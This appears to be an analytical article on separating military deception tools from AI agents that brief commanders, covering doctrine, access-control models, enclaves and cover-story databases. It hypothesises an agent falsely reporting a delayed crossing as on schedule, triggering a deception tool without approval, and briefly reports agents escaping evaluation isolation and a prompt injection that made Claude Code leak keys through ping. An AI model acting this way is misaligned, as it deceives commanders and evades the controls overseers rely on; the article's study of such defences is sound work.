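# Keeping military deception tools apart from the AI agents that advise commanders: enclaves, authorization and tool-call controls

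## Military deception and the agents that advise commanders

Military deception misleads an enemy's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Armies do it with dummy equipment, staged movements, false radio messages and planted documents. Staffs plan it in secret, mostly on classified computer networks.

The US armed forces are now putting AI agents on such networks. These agents are programs built around a language model that can search records, draft plans and operate other software with little supervision, and briefing commanders is an obvious use for them. A headquarters could therefore end up with tools for producing convincing falsehoods close to an agent whose reports the commander must be able to believe. Engineers and security officers have several ways to keep the two apart, including closed networks, expiring permissions, checks on the commands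 an agent sends to other software, and human approval. Some of these controls limit only what an agent can read and others limit what it can do, but it is not clear that any of them changes what it tends to say.

### What counts as military deception

Two US manuals give the standard public definitions: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), for the armed forces as a whole, and the US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019). Both define military deception as actions that deliberately mislead the decision makers of an enemy force or violent extremist group, so that the enemy does, or doesn't do, specific things that help the friendly mission. If the aim is to make an enemy general move his reserves, the deception fails if he believes the false story but leaves them where they are. The Joint Chiefs teach planners to work through what the target sees, what he concludes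 from it and what he then does.

The Army separates three kinds, which differ in scale and in whom they aim at:

- Military deception in the narrow sense supports campaigns and major operations. The combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations in a region, plan most of it. The Army contributes but does not run it alone.
- Tactical deception supports battles. A local commander uses it for a passing advantage, such as hiding a weak point in the line, and it may aim no higher than the enemy troops opposite.
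- Deception in support of operations security aims at foreign intelligence services. Planners use it to bury the true signs of an operation among false ones, and they do not expect it to produce a particular enemy decision.

In everyday use the first term covers all three.

For military deception planners, the deception target is the enemy decision maker with the authority to do what they want. Conduits are the paths along which information reaches him, such as his satellites, radio intercept units and analysts. The deception story is the account that planners want him to piece together for himself, written to read like his own staff's intelligence estimate. Planners can convey it by physical means (decoys, troop movements), technical means (false radio networks, radar emissions) or administrative means (written or spoken material, such as a request for a port call that enemy agents are likely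 to notice).

Much military deception is lawful. The US Army lists false radio messages, planted information and dummy airfields among legitimate ruses of war. It forbids perfidy, which means abusing the protection of the law of war, for instance by pretending to surrender. It also advises planners to use as little falsehood as they can, because a true observation might contradict any false item. A good deception is therefore mostly true, which makes it hard for either side to detect.

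The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 is the best-known case. The Allies wanted the German high command to expect the invasion at the Pas de Calais. By then the Germans could no longer fly reconnaissance and relied on intercepted radio traffic. A special Allied unit, the 5th Wireless Group, had a new transmitter with which a small team could imitate a whole radio network. Its members observed real exercises in Yorkshire and off the Scottish coast, then wrote scripts, rehearsed them and performed them with troops stationed nearby. They left in missed phrases, requests to repeat and people talking over each other, because real conversation has them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff credit the wider deception with leading the Germans to reinforce Calais with an entire field army. A language model can now write such scripts, including the imperfections, quickly and in bulk.

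Outsiders can read only some of the newer rules. The 2012 text is out of date, since the Army's references include a joint edition from February 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*, that later edition has restricted distribution, and the Defense Department's instruction on the subject is classified. The core definition seems unchanged, because the Army quotes it from the joint manual and the wording matches the 2012 text exactly. The Marine Corps replaced its twelve-year-old manual in June 2024 with a partly classified doctrine, as Military.com reported in *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine*. It is unclear whether the Army has replaced its 2019 manual.

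### Secrecy and honesty toward one's own side

A deception usually fails once the enemy learns of it, so the services hide it from most of their own people. They apply a strict need-to-know rule, under which a person must have both a security clearance and a particular duty that requires the information. In the US Army, the military deception officer keeps access rosters of who may see the material. Only a few people see the whole plan, and others see the portion that concerns them. The plan goes into a separate appendix to the operation order, usually classified at least as high as the order, and the Army tells planners to keep it off unprotected networks and out of unsecured email.

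Planners in other staff sections may also not know that a deception exists, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave it to the senior deception planner to approach those whose part of the plan could benefit from one. Some units may not know they are taking part in a deception. In some operations, only a select group of senior commanders and staff officers will know which actions are purely deceptive. The Joint Chiefs concede that this secrecy can confuse the force and that commanders need to watch it closely. It is also hard to reconcile with their requirement that planners fit each deception to the real operation.

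If most of the staff do not know which signals are false, some false signals will enter the staff's own picture of the battle. The Army therefore makes deception officers responsible for internal processes that identify and isolate the by-products of a deception, so that nobody unknowingly passes them to the commander as accurate. The intelligence section must also help stop deception material it has collected by accident from being reported up the chain of command as fact. Both duties depend on someone recognizing the material as deceptive, and need-to-know restrictions limit how many people can.

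Staff may hide a deception from colleagues, but Army rules restrict whom it may target. The Army prohibits deception activities, including the planning for them, from targeting, misleading or trying to influence the US Government, Congress, the American public or the American news media, whether openly or by implication. Legal staff review all deception activities with this rule in mind. The Joint Chiefs' 2012 list covers Congress, the public and the news media, but not the Government as a whole. According to Military.com, the 2024 Marine Corps doctrine also covers the public, Congress and the media. The Army's broader wording matters to commanders because an American headquarters is part of the US Government, so on a plain reading the rule prohibits any deception directed at one.

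Planners can break the ban without meaning to. The joint definition of a conduit includes open-source intelligence and news media, and a false report that reaches an enemy through a newspaper also reaches the newspaper's other readers. Planners have to involve public affairs officers whenever the press or public might see part of a deception.

The services hold military information support operations, which use messages to influence foreign audiences, to a higher standard of truth than deception. These messages are "generally truth based" for a practical reason, which is that an audience that has caught the sender in a lie will discount the next message. The Army and the Joint Chiefs both point out that no law or policy requires this. Deception only has to be believable to its target, and some of its methods lose their value after one use. A headquarters can therefore apply two standards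 of truthfulness at the same time, and deception planners must coordinate with the influence staff so that neither effort undermines the other.

All of these arrangements developed around people. A planner who is not on the roster stays out of the meeting and in any case cannot read ten thousand files in a morning, but an AI agent with access to the files can.

### AI agents and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, send a message or move anything. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it work through a task in repeated steps and use outside programs. Those programs are its tools, and a tool call is the model's structured request for a tool to carry out an operation.

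Suppose a commander asks which bridges in his area can carry tanks.

1. The surrounding software passes the question to the model together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool needs. One tool might search engineer reports by place and date.
2. The model produces a short piece of text in a fixed format. It names the search tool and fills in the inputs, for example a stretch of river and the past 48 hours.
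3. The surrounding software reads this request, checks its format and runs the search, using an account and permissions that administrators have set up.
4. The software adds the search results to the text that the model is working from.
5. The model then produces another request, perhaps for the weight limit of one bridge, or it writes an answer.

The model never accesses the database directly. It produces a request, which other software carries out or rejects, so a control can act between the request and its execution. This is true of both harmless and dangerous tools. A tool that transmits false radio messages would appear to the model as another entry in the list, with a name, a description and some inputs.

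A sentence in the agent's final briefing takes effect when the commander reads it. This requires no tool call, so a control that inspects only tool calls would not cover it.

Any text the model works from can also shape its output, whether it is the commander's question, standing instructions, an extract from a staff report or the output of an earlier tool call. A false order written to look genuine reaches the model as text like the rest, and the model has little basis for telling it from a real one unless somebody has labeled it or something else in the text contradicts it.

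### Agents on US military networks in 2026

In December 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff commercial language models for unclassified work. Its January 2026 AI strategy included a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes. In May 2026, it made agreements to bring AI onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department uses impact levels to rate how sensitive the information on a cloud system may be. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and Level 7 is the usual label for more highly classified systems. Publicly known uses for agents include targeting and cyber operations.

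Announcements of this kind give aims and security levels, but little is public about which agents brief which commanders, what tools those agents can call, or whether any of them runs on a network that also holds deception plans.

The record on AI used for deception is even thinner. Deception by software is not new, and the established methods do not require a language model. The US Army describes false servers, imitation network traffic and stores of false data as ways to draw an enemy's attention away from real systems, and Marine Corps doctrine includes dummy networks and transmissions that imitate a force of a given size. US Special Operations Command has told industry that it wants deepfake technology for influence operations, which is evidence of interest but not of use. The Army's 2019 manual has no index entry for artificial intelligence. It does mention automated decision aids, but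 as enemy tools for planners to study before they try to mislead the enemy.

It is therefore not publicly known whether any US headquarters has connected an AI agent to a deception tool. The classified instructions may cover this at length or not at all. Any account of how an agent and a deception tool might interact has to use a hypothetical case.

### A corps headquarters and four test cases

The corps, a formation of several divisions, is the lowest level at which the Army authorizes a dedicated post for a deception officer. At division and below, the commander gives the job to someone already on the staff.

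The corps intends to cross a river in the south. As its part of a joint deception plan, it wants the enemy to expect the crossing in the north. Its deception cell, the small group cleared to plan and run the deception, has three tools. The first generates and transmits radio traffic for a northern division that does not exist. The second plans decoy positions with dummy vehicles and bridging equipment, and switches on emitters that make them look real to enemy sensors. The third drafts false orders and supply requests and delivers them through channels the enemy is known to watch.

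The commander also has a general-purpose agent, called the command-facing agent. It reads reports from across the staff, answers his questions and drafts the morning briefing. It can call ordinary tools to search records, draw maps and send messages to subordinate units. The commander knows about the deception, but his agent is not on the access roster.

Four things could go wrong:

- Leak. The agent reads deception material that it is not cleared for. Somebody has saved the deception appendix in a shared folder, a search for bridging units returns it, and the northern decoys turn up, labeled as decoys, in a briefing for forty officers.
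- Unauthorized use. The agent triggers a deception tool without approval. The commander asks for help in holding the enemy's reserve in the north, the radio tool is on the agent's list, and false traffic goes out that nobody with the authority has agreed to.
- Inherited falsehood. The agent innocently reports planted material as fact. The corps's own signals staff pick up the imaginary division on the radio and log it, and the agent counts that division among the forces available.
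- False report. The agent tells its commander what it has reason to think untrue. Two engineer reports show that the real bridging equipment is a day late. The agent has both reports in front of it, and its briefing has the crossing on schedule.

Existing doctrine has a rule for people that roughly fits each of the first three. The need-to-know rule addresses the leak, approval of the plan addresses unauthorized use, and the duty to isolate by-products addresses the inherited falsehood. Deception doctrine governs what a force does to its enemy and has no rule for the false report. American military law makes it a crime for a human officer to give a false official statement knowingly and with intent to deceive, but a court-martial cannot try software.

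An agent also needs no deception tool to produce a false report. It only has to be able to write a briefing, so it could do this without access to the deception cell, its plans or its transmitters. The result may look just like a falsehood repeated from the agent's sources. A commander who reads that a division stands ready in the north cannot tell from the sentence whether the agent was fooled or had accurate information. Someone has to reconstruct what the agent had read to find out.

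## What a control can limit: access, action or disposition

A headquarters can limit its commander's agent by controlling what the model reads, which of its requested operations are carried out, or how the model is trained.

An access limit controls what information an agent can read. If the file server blocks the command-facing agent from opening the deception cell's folder, the agent cannot quote the northern decoy plan in a briefing, regardless of what it might have done with the plan.

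An action limit works outside the model and controls which operations take effect. If the surrounding software rejects the agent's call to the radio tool, the corps transmits nothing, even if the agent keeps repeating the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, counts this as a success. Under its definition, a prohibited action is not a security violation if the system blocks it before execution.

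Disposition is what a model tends to do or say when no external control stops it. Forty rejected tool calls are evidence of a disposition, but rejecting them does not change it. Developers try to shape disposition through training, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee. The probability that the guarantee holds depends on the inputs and the context.

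One way to tell these limits apart is to imagine that the corps replaces its model with a worse one. If the access and action limits are sound, the new model still can't open the folder or use the transmitter. Any protection the corps loses in the swap depended on the old model's disposition.

If administrators leave the radio tool off the agent's list, the model never reads the tool's description, which is an access limit. But if the surrounding software would still carry out a call to the tool, a stray document that names it could lead the model to make one. The corps has an action limit only if the software refuses the call.

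An agent's plain-text report to the commander is also an action. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, defines modifying information as changing it so that a later observer ends up in a different state. A briefing that leads the commander to order a crossing tonight instead of tomorrow fits that definition well, but usually no control checks the briefing before it reaches him.

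### Confidentiality: reading up and writing down

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how the Air Force avoided the problem on most systems of the time by clearing every user for the most secret material on the machine and treating them all as equally reliable. This eliminated the malicious insider "by definition", because it assumed that every user had a trustworthy disposition. Anderson's panel wanted a defense that would hold against a hostile user, and it blamed much of the existing weakness on the lack of a model for turning security requirements into specifications.

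The model in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) divides a computer system into subjects, which are programs acting for users, and objects, such as files. Each subject and object has a security level, made up of a classification and a set of categories. One level is less than or equal to another if its classification is no higher and the other level includes all its categories.

A subject may read an object only if L(object) ≤ L(subject) (no reading up), and may write to it only if L(subject) ≤ L(object) (no writing down).

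Suppose the corps labels its deception appendix Secret with the category "deception", and the command-facing agent runs at Secret with no categories. The agent's classification is high enough to read the appendix, but it lacks the category, so L(appendix) ≤ L(agent) is false and the system refuses the read. Now suppose an agent inside the deception cell, running at Secret with the deception category, tries to save its notes in the ordinary staff folder. The folder lacks the category, so L(cell agent) ≤ L(folder) is false and the system refuses the write. The two rules prevent the leak as long as the labels are right. If a planner retypes the appendix as a Secret document without the category, the command-facing agent can read it.

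The ban on writing down applies even though the cell's agent may have had nothing secret in its notes. Bell (1974), in a later volume of the same series, explained why. A subject that can read a secret file while writing to a less secret one might copy material across. The label on the less secret file would then no longer match its contents, and the system would have lost control of the information. The system must therefore prevent a subject from having both these kinds of access at once, whether or not it would misuse them.

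Bell then saw that the write rule was too strict, because some programs can be relied on not to mix levels. He exempted these trusted subjects, but only after someone has demonstrated that they will not cause the compromise the rule exists to prevent. A radio deception tool works from a secret plan and transmits to the enemy, so it writes from a higher level to a lower one. Either a person releases each message or the tool needs an exemption. If a language model writes the messages, the exemption depends on the model's disposition.

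The confidentiality rules also do little to prevent unauthorized use. MITRE extends them to one program calling another and requires L(caller) ≤ L(program called). The command-facing agent, at plain Secret, may therefore send a request up to the radio tool in the deception category. The request can make the tool transmit false traffic without breaching confidentiality, because no secret passes down to the agent.

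### Integrity: the rules in reverse

A system can keep a file secret and still let people ruin it. MITRE's example is a database of interstate transport routes that many programs read for routine purposes but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but hardly anyone should be able to change it, and no single confidentiality label can enforce both rules.

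Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level, I. For a subject, it reflects how far the organization trusts the user not to tamper with information. For an object, it reflects the damage that tampering could do. His strict integrity policy turns each of the confidentiality inequalities around:

| Operation | Confidentiality | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read | L(object) ≤ L(subject) | I(subject) ≤ I(object) |
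| Write | L(subject) ≤ L(object) | I(object) ≤ I(subject) |
| Call another program | L(caller) ≤ L(program called) | I(program called) ≤ I(caller) |

A subject may not read material less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

The corps can try this on the inherited falsehood. Suppose it rates unconfirmed radio intercepts low, and the commander's agent and the morning briefing high. To read the intercept log, the agent would need I(agent) ≤ I(log), or high ≤ low, which is false. It never learns of the imaginary northern division and cannot count it among the forces available. If administrators run the agent at low instead, it can read the log but can no longer write to the briefing, because I(briefing) ≤ I(agent) is now false. For anything to pass from the log to the briefing through the agent, both conditions would have to hold:

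I(briefing) ≤ I(agent) ≤ I(log)

MITRE extends this chain through any number of programs and files to prove that information can stay at its integrity level or move down, but never up.

An agent that cannot read unconfirmed intercepts is not much use to an intelligence staff, whose raw material is mostly unconfirmed. MITRE describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, the agent may read the log, but its level then drops to low until someone restarts it. Under the ring policy, the agent may read anything and keep its level, but the program itself has to judge whether what it has read is sound. The ring policy is the closest to how a human staff works, but with a language model, it again depends on the model's judgment and disposition.

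Integrity levels can also have compartments, like the categories on secret material. If the radio tool carries a deception compartment and the command-facing agent doesn't, the rule on calling programs stops the unauthorized use that the confidentiality rules allowed. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the commander has approved a particular deception, so the deception cell's own agent, which has the right compartment, could call the tool without that approval.

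### The reference monitor

These inequalities are only statements until something enforces them. A reference monitor is the component that receives every request by a subject to use an object, compares it with the policy and allows or refuses it. MITRE lists three properties that it must have:

- It is complete. Every access goes through it, with no other route to the files or tools.
- It is protected. Nobody can alter it without authority, whether by malice or by accident.
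- Its behavior is provably correct. In practice, this means keeping it small, because people cannot verify a large and complicated program with much confidence.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the monitor at the agent's action boundary, where requests for files, commands, network connections and other operations leave the model. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, as long as together they cover every relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them. The paper treats the model as untrusted and as a possible attacker of the monitor. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced model-level safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

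Christodorescu and colleagues object to having a second language model decide which requests to allow, although this would be simpler. They argue that if a monitor is right 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent, and that nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly. They also doubt that tool calls are always a good place to check, because a single request from an agent that works by clicks and keystrokes may show almost nothing about what the agent is trying to do.

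### The confinement problem

Some programs need the secret to do their work. The deception cell's drafting agent cannot write a convincing false order without reading the plan, so an access limit won't work. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to keep such a program from passing what it reads to anyone but its user.

Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a program can leak information. The program can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can encode a customer's data in the figures of a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, which nobody designed to carry information. For instance, it might vary its load on the computer, and an accomplice could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

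Agents have already leaked data in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer responds. The agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a code file. It read secret keys from the user's machine and put them in the address it gave to ping. When the computer looked up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

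Complete isolation would solve the confinement problem, but it would also stop a drafting agent from delivering drafts and a briefing agent from reporting to the commander. The briefing agent's report is a legitimate output and the reason the headquarters runs the agent.

### A false sentence that satisfies every rule

In the false report case, suppose the two engineer reports, the agent and the briefing are all Secret with no categories, and all have high integrity. The agent reads that the bridging equipment is late but writes that the crossing is on schedule.

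Reading requires L(reports) ≤ L(agent) and I(agent) ≤ I(reports). Writing requires L(agent) ≤ L(briefing) and I(briefing) ≤ I(agent). All four conditions hold because the two sides of each are equal. The reference monitor checks each access and correctly allows it. But the agent, which the system trusts, uses accurate data to write a false sentence, and the commander receives it. The labels and access decisions would have been the same if the agent had written that the equipment was a day late.

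Neither model represents what a sentence claims, so neither can show whether it is true. A confidentiality label shows who may see the sentence, and an integrity label shows how far the organization trusts its source. An enemy deserter's report may have low integrity and still be correct. The cell's approved but deliberately false orders may deserve a high integrity label, because authorized planners wrote them and nobody has tampered with them.

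Biba considered a program to have integrity if it could be trusted to keep to a defined code of behavior, whether or not that code was a good one. He assumed someone had already shown that the program worked properly, and used access rules to keep others from corrupting it. He left faults inside the program to program verification, which means proving from the code that the program does what it should. Nobody can yet prove in this way that a language model is honest.

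Access rules protect secrecy more easily than accuracy. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on access control, notes that a subject cannot leak a confidential item without reading it, but can introduce low-integrity information without reading anything. The corps can therefore prevent its agent from revealing the decoy plan by denying it access to the plan. Withholding the engineer reports would not stop the agent from falsely writing that the crossing is on schedule, and would leave it with less information about the crossing.

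## Classified network enclaves

The access rules of the 1970s allow people with different clearances to share one computer if software checks every request correctly. The US armed forces also keep secret material on a separate network, which is a cruder method. An enclave is a network or computing environment with its own boundary, security level and list of permitted users. An agent with no connection to the enclave cannot even request a file there.

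### How the Defense Department separates its networks

The Defense Department has one main network for unclassified work, NIPRNet, and another for material up to Secret, SIPRNet. It sorts the cloud services that hold its data by impact level. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the agency that runs much of the department's network infrastructure, lists four levels:

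- Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special controls.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information.
- Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret.

Level 7 is not on the list, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term". An older Department of Defense cloud guide refers missions classified above Secret to other department and intelligence agency policies.

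A level 6 cloud must serve only the department or the federal government, and it must either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. It also needs dedicated equipment in buildings approved for classified work, according to STIG Viewer's *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2025). The DoD chief information officer's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) forbids putting data on a cloud service of a lower level than the data requires. The corps's deception appendix is Secret, so these rules keep it off the unclassified GenAI.mil.

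The commander's agent and the deception cell both work at Secret, so classification levels do not keep the deception tools away from the agent. Separation within a level depends on compartments, which are bodies of information with their own access lists. A special access program is a stricter version, with access and handling rules beyond those the classification alone requires. Both correspond to the categories in the Bell–LaPadula inequality.

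A compartment can be a separate network in a locked room, with no route for requests from other networks. It can also be a folder with a short access list on shared servers, in which case separation depends on software correctly allowing or refusing each request. Gateways at the edge of the wider network do not help much here. The Playbook warns that the gateways between the department's networks and commercial clouds do not protect the application or enclave on the cloud side, which its owner has to protect separately.

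### A model inside the boundary

The May 2026 agreements cover eight companies, but the War Department (the present administration's name for the Defense Department) did not announce when the companies' models would be available on classified networks. Department staff created hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. If they did the same on a classified network, administrators would have to decide what each agent may read.

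A model can run inside an enclave without any connection to the company that made it. Engineers copy its weights, the numbers that training produced, onto servers behind the boundary. German (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, relying mostly on companies that sell it. The commercial model arrives with no classified information in it. Classified documents stay in a separate library. For each question, software searches the library and gives the model the passages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In German's example, an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq can query a library about Iraq but gets no answer about Chinese military technology, because neither her library nor the model contains the material.

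The deception appendix would pass through such a system as follows.

1. A planner saves the appendix on the file server and labels it Secret with the category "deception".
2. An indexing program splits it into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores the numbers, the text and the label in the retrieval index.
3. The commander asks his agent where the corps's bridging equipment is. The search software turns the question into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages closest in meaning. The description of the northern decoys is a very close match.
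4. The software compares the label on that passage with the agent's clearance. The agent lacks the deception category, so the software withholds the passage. This is the point of refusal.
5. The software passes the remaining results to the model, which writes an answer from them.

If the agent requests the appendix by name instead of searching for it, the file server refuses in the same way. No access limit remains after step 4. Once a passage is in the text the model is working from, only the model's disposition keeps it out of the briefing. The comparison also has to use the agent's own clearance, because the commander is allowed to read the appendix and a search under his account would return it.

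### How separation weakens without an attack

A retrieval index copies the documents in a library, but the permissions on the original files do not automatically apply to the copy. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom, who works for a technology vendor, describes a search of one index that covers documents at several levels. The search retrieves a passage that the analyst is not permitted to see, and the information leaks to her in a summary even though she never opens the document.

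Wilcom wants every passage labeled with its classification, compartments and access list. He prefers a single index with strong filters to a separate index for each level, because separate indexes duplicate data and lose context. That may be right for a large intelligence library, but a separate index looks safer for a deception cell. The cell has few files and few readers, so duplication would be a small burden, and a single missing label in a shared index could expose the whole plan.

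Memory kept between tasks creates the same problem more slowly. Suppose one agent helps the deception cell in the morning and the general staff in the afternoon. In the morning it saves a note, drawn from a document in the deception category, that the northern bridging units are decoys. If the software stores the note under the agent's ordinary label, the agent can use it in the afternoon's briefing. German reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session. This prevents the leak but also erases information the staff would like the agent to keep. Separate agents with separate memories would avoid that loss.

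If classified text ends up in the wrong place, encryption can help with the cleanup. DISA requires the department to be able to hold the only keys to its stored data, and destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. DISA cautions against using one key for large amounts of data, since destroying it would also make unrelated files unreadable. An index or a memory store can have its own key, but a single document's effect on a model's weights can't be encrypted separately.

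The Pentagon has considered training AI models on classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* carries the opening of an MIT Technology Review report on the plans, which were still under discussion. According to The Decoder's March 2026 account, models could already read classified data but had not been allowed to learn from it. Under the plans it describes, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, limit company access to staff with clearances, and test the method on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would take place in a data center approved for classified projects.

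A secure building keeps outsiders away from the training data but does not separate insiders from one another. After training, the contents of a deception plan might influence any answer, and the weights contain no labeled passage for the software to withhold at step 4. The whole model would need a label at least as high as the most highly classified data it was trained on, and the label would have to include every category in that data. A command-facing agent without the deception category could then not use the model at all. If administrators gave the model a lower label, a well-chosen question might reveal part of the plan. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The department could train a separate copy for each compartment,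 but the cost would grow with the number of compartments.

### Inference from harmless records

An agent can also work out a secret from records it is authorized to read. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper from the early 1990s in the National Security Agency's journal, analyzes how this happens in databases. In one example, a table visible to uncleared readers lists a reconnaissance flight as carrying medical supplies to Europe. Three other unclassified tables list the pilot of each flight, the organization each pilot belongs to and the kind of mission each organization flies. A reader who joins these three tables learns the flight's real purpose.

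In another example, an organization's specialty in the Russian language is confidential. The unclassified entry, a cover story, lists the specialty only as "language" but includes the organization's real telephone number. A reader could look up the number in an unclassified phone book to find an employee, then infer the specialty from an unclassified table showing what that employee studied.

The paper turns this into a test of the database's design. A path is a chain of tables that connects two facts. Its level combines the highest classification of any table on the path with all their compartments. Suppose a direct path runs from the organization to its specialty, and a roundabout path reaches the same specialty by way of something in the cover story. The design is unsafe if

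L(direct path) ≤ L(roundabout path) is false.

In the example, the direct path is Confidential and the roundabout path is Unclassified, so a reader without Confidential clearance can reach the secret by the roundabout path. The designers could prevent this by adding a second cover story for the telephone number or raising the classification of one of the tables.

The test checks only how the tables connect, not what they contain, and it detects only cover stories that undermine themselves. The paper also acknowledges that an uncleared reader may know enough about the world to see that a story is implausible. A language model has a great deal of this knowledge and can compare thousands of records in one task.

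In the corps, for example, the staff's fuel and ration returns might be classified Secret but not carry the deception category. If the northern division transmits by radio all day but draws no fuel or rations, the agent could infer that the division does not exist. Including this in a briefing for forty officers would leak the deception, but leaving it out would mislead a commander who relies on the agent to know the strength of his force. A control that blocks the inference to protect the secret would also remove the agent's warning that it had been given false information.

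### Wrong labels and the 2026 classification pilot

Every check on what an agent reads depends on a label that someone chose. The Defense Department's labels are not very reliable. A public notice in August 2026 described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification, hundreds of officials with authority to classify information, and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

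*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on October 5. The memo orders a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the Defense Department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Specially designated officials have made those decisions until now. The department did not immediately answer a question about which AI models it would use.

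Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labeling errors. He thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. But he warned that AI could make mistakes faster and that they might go unnoticed. Releasing many harmless items more quickly could also let an adversary piece together sensitive information, which is the inference problem again.

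Deception plans are among the small share of information for which a wrong label matters a great deal. They may also be unusually hard to label by content, because a good false order reads like a real one. An automated system that labels such an order from its wording alone may file it as an ordinary Secret document, without the deception category. The commander's agent would then receive the order through the index with nothing to indicate that it was false. The wrong label would therefore both leak deception material and give the agent false information.

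Over-classification can mislead the commander too. For example, the system might assign the deception category to a genuine engineer report about late bridging equipment because the decoy plan also discusses bridges. The software would then withhold the report from the agent. If the agent has no other source, it will tell the commander that the crossing is on schedule and have no reason to think this is false.

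### Cover stories in a multilevel database

So far the agent has encountered deception material by accident, but database researchers have also designed systems that deliberately give false information to readers with lower clearances. A multilevel database holds information at several classification levels and shows each reader only what their clearance allows. With polyinstantiation, the database stores different versions of the same entry at different levels.

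Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, use a starship as their example:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Level of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Unclassified |
| Enterprise | Spying | Rigel | Secret |

A reader without a clearance sees only the first row, in which both facts are false, while a reader with a Secret clearance sees both rows and can treat the Secret row as true.

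Such pairs first troubled researchers because they could arise by accident. Suppose a Secret user has entered Rigel as the destination, and an uncleared user, who sees a blank field, tries to enter Talos. If the database rejects the entry, the uncleared user learns that a secret destination exists. If it accepts the entry and overwrites the field, it erases the secret destination. Keeping both values avoids both problems, but leaves the database with two conflicting destinations.

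Sandhu and Jajodia (1991), in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets*, proposed a method that requires no false entry. A cleared user logs in at the unclassified level and marks the destination "restricted", then logs in at the Secret level and enters the real destination, Rigel. Uncleared users can no longer fill in the field, so no second version appears. They can tell that something is hidden, but a trusted person has decided to reveal that much.

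In the cover-story paper, which followed in 1992, the same researchers allowed false rows under strict conditions. A cleared user must request one with a special command, and each entry can have only one row per level. "Restricted" can still be used for fields that don't need a cover story. A reader uses the same query in either case and doesn't need to know that cover stories exist.

The corps could store its imaginary division in this way. One row, marked only Secret, lists the division at full strength in the north. A second row, in the deception category, records that the division consists of radio traffic. The commander has access to that category, so his own search would return both rows. His agent does not, so its search returns only the false row. The agent then includes the division in the available forces when it briefs the commander, who would have been better informed if he had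 searched the database himself.

The false row is at the agent's level, so L(row) ≤ L(agent) is true and the access rules correctly allow the read. The integrity rules may not help either, since the row, like the cell's false orders, may warrant a high integrity label. The designers intended any reader with this clearance to accept the false row as true.

Marking the division's strength "restricted" would let the agent report that it lacks a figure, but every officer with a Secret clearance would also see that something about the division is unusual. *Inference and Cover Stories* gives this as the reason for cover stories, since people get curious about a gap but are satisfied by a plausible answer. The paper also describes a milder kind of story that is vague but true. For example, a reader at a lower level sees that an aircraft carries "equipment", and a reader with a higher clearance sees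 "electronic equipment". An entry saying that the northern division is unavailable for new tasks would be true and would keep it out of the agent's count, though a careful staff officer might still wonder why.

False rows also complicate corrections. In the 1992 design, a cleared row can take some of its fields from the row below, so changing those fields in the lower row also changes them in the higher one. This keeps shared facts consistent, but if the commander's agent changes the division's location in the plain Secret row, the cell's record may change too.

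Cuppens and Gabillon (2001), in *Cover Story Management*, called polyinstantiation ambiguous and proposed another way to represent cover stories. Two conflicting rows can mean a deliberate lie, an uncorrected error, or two different ships with the same name. Sandhu and Jajodia themselves noted in 1992 that people had little experience with multilevel databases of any kind. It is unclear whether any current US command system uses polyinstantiation to store cover stories.

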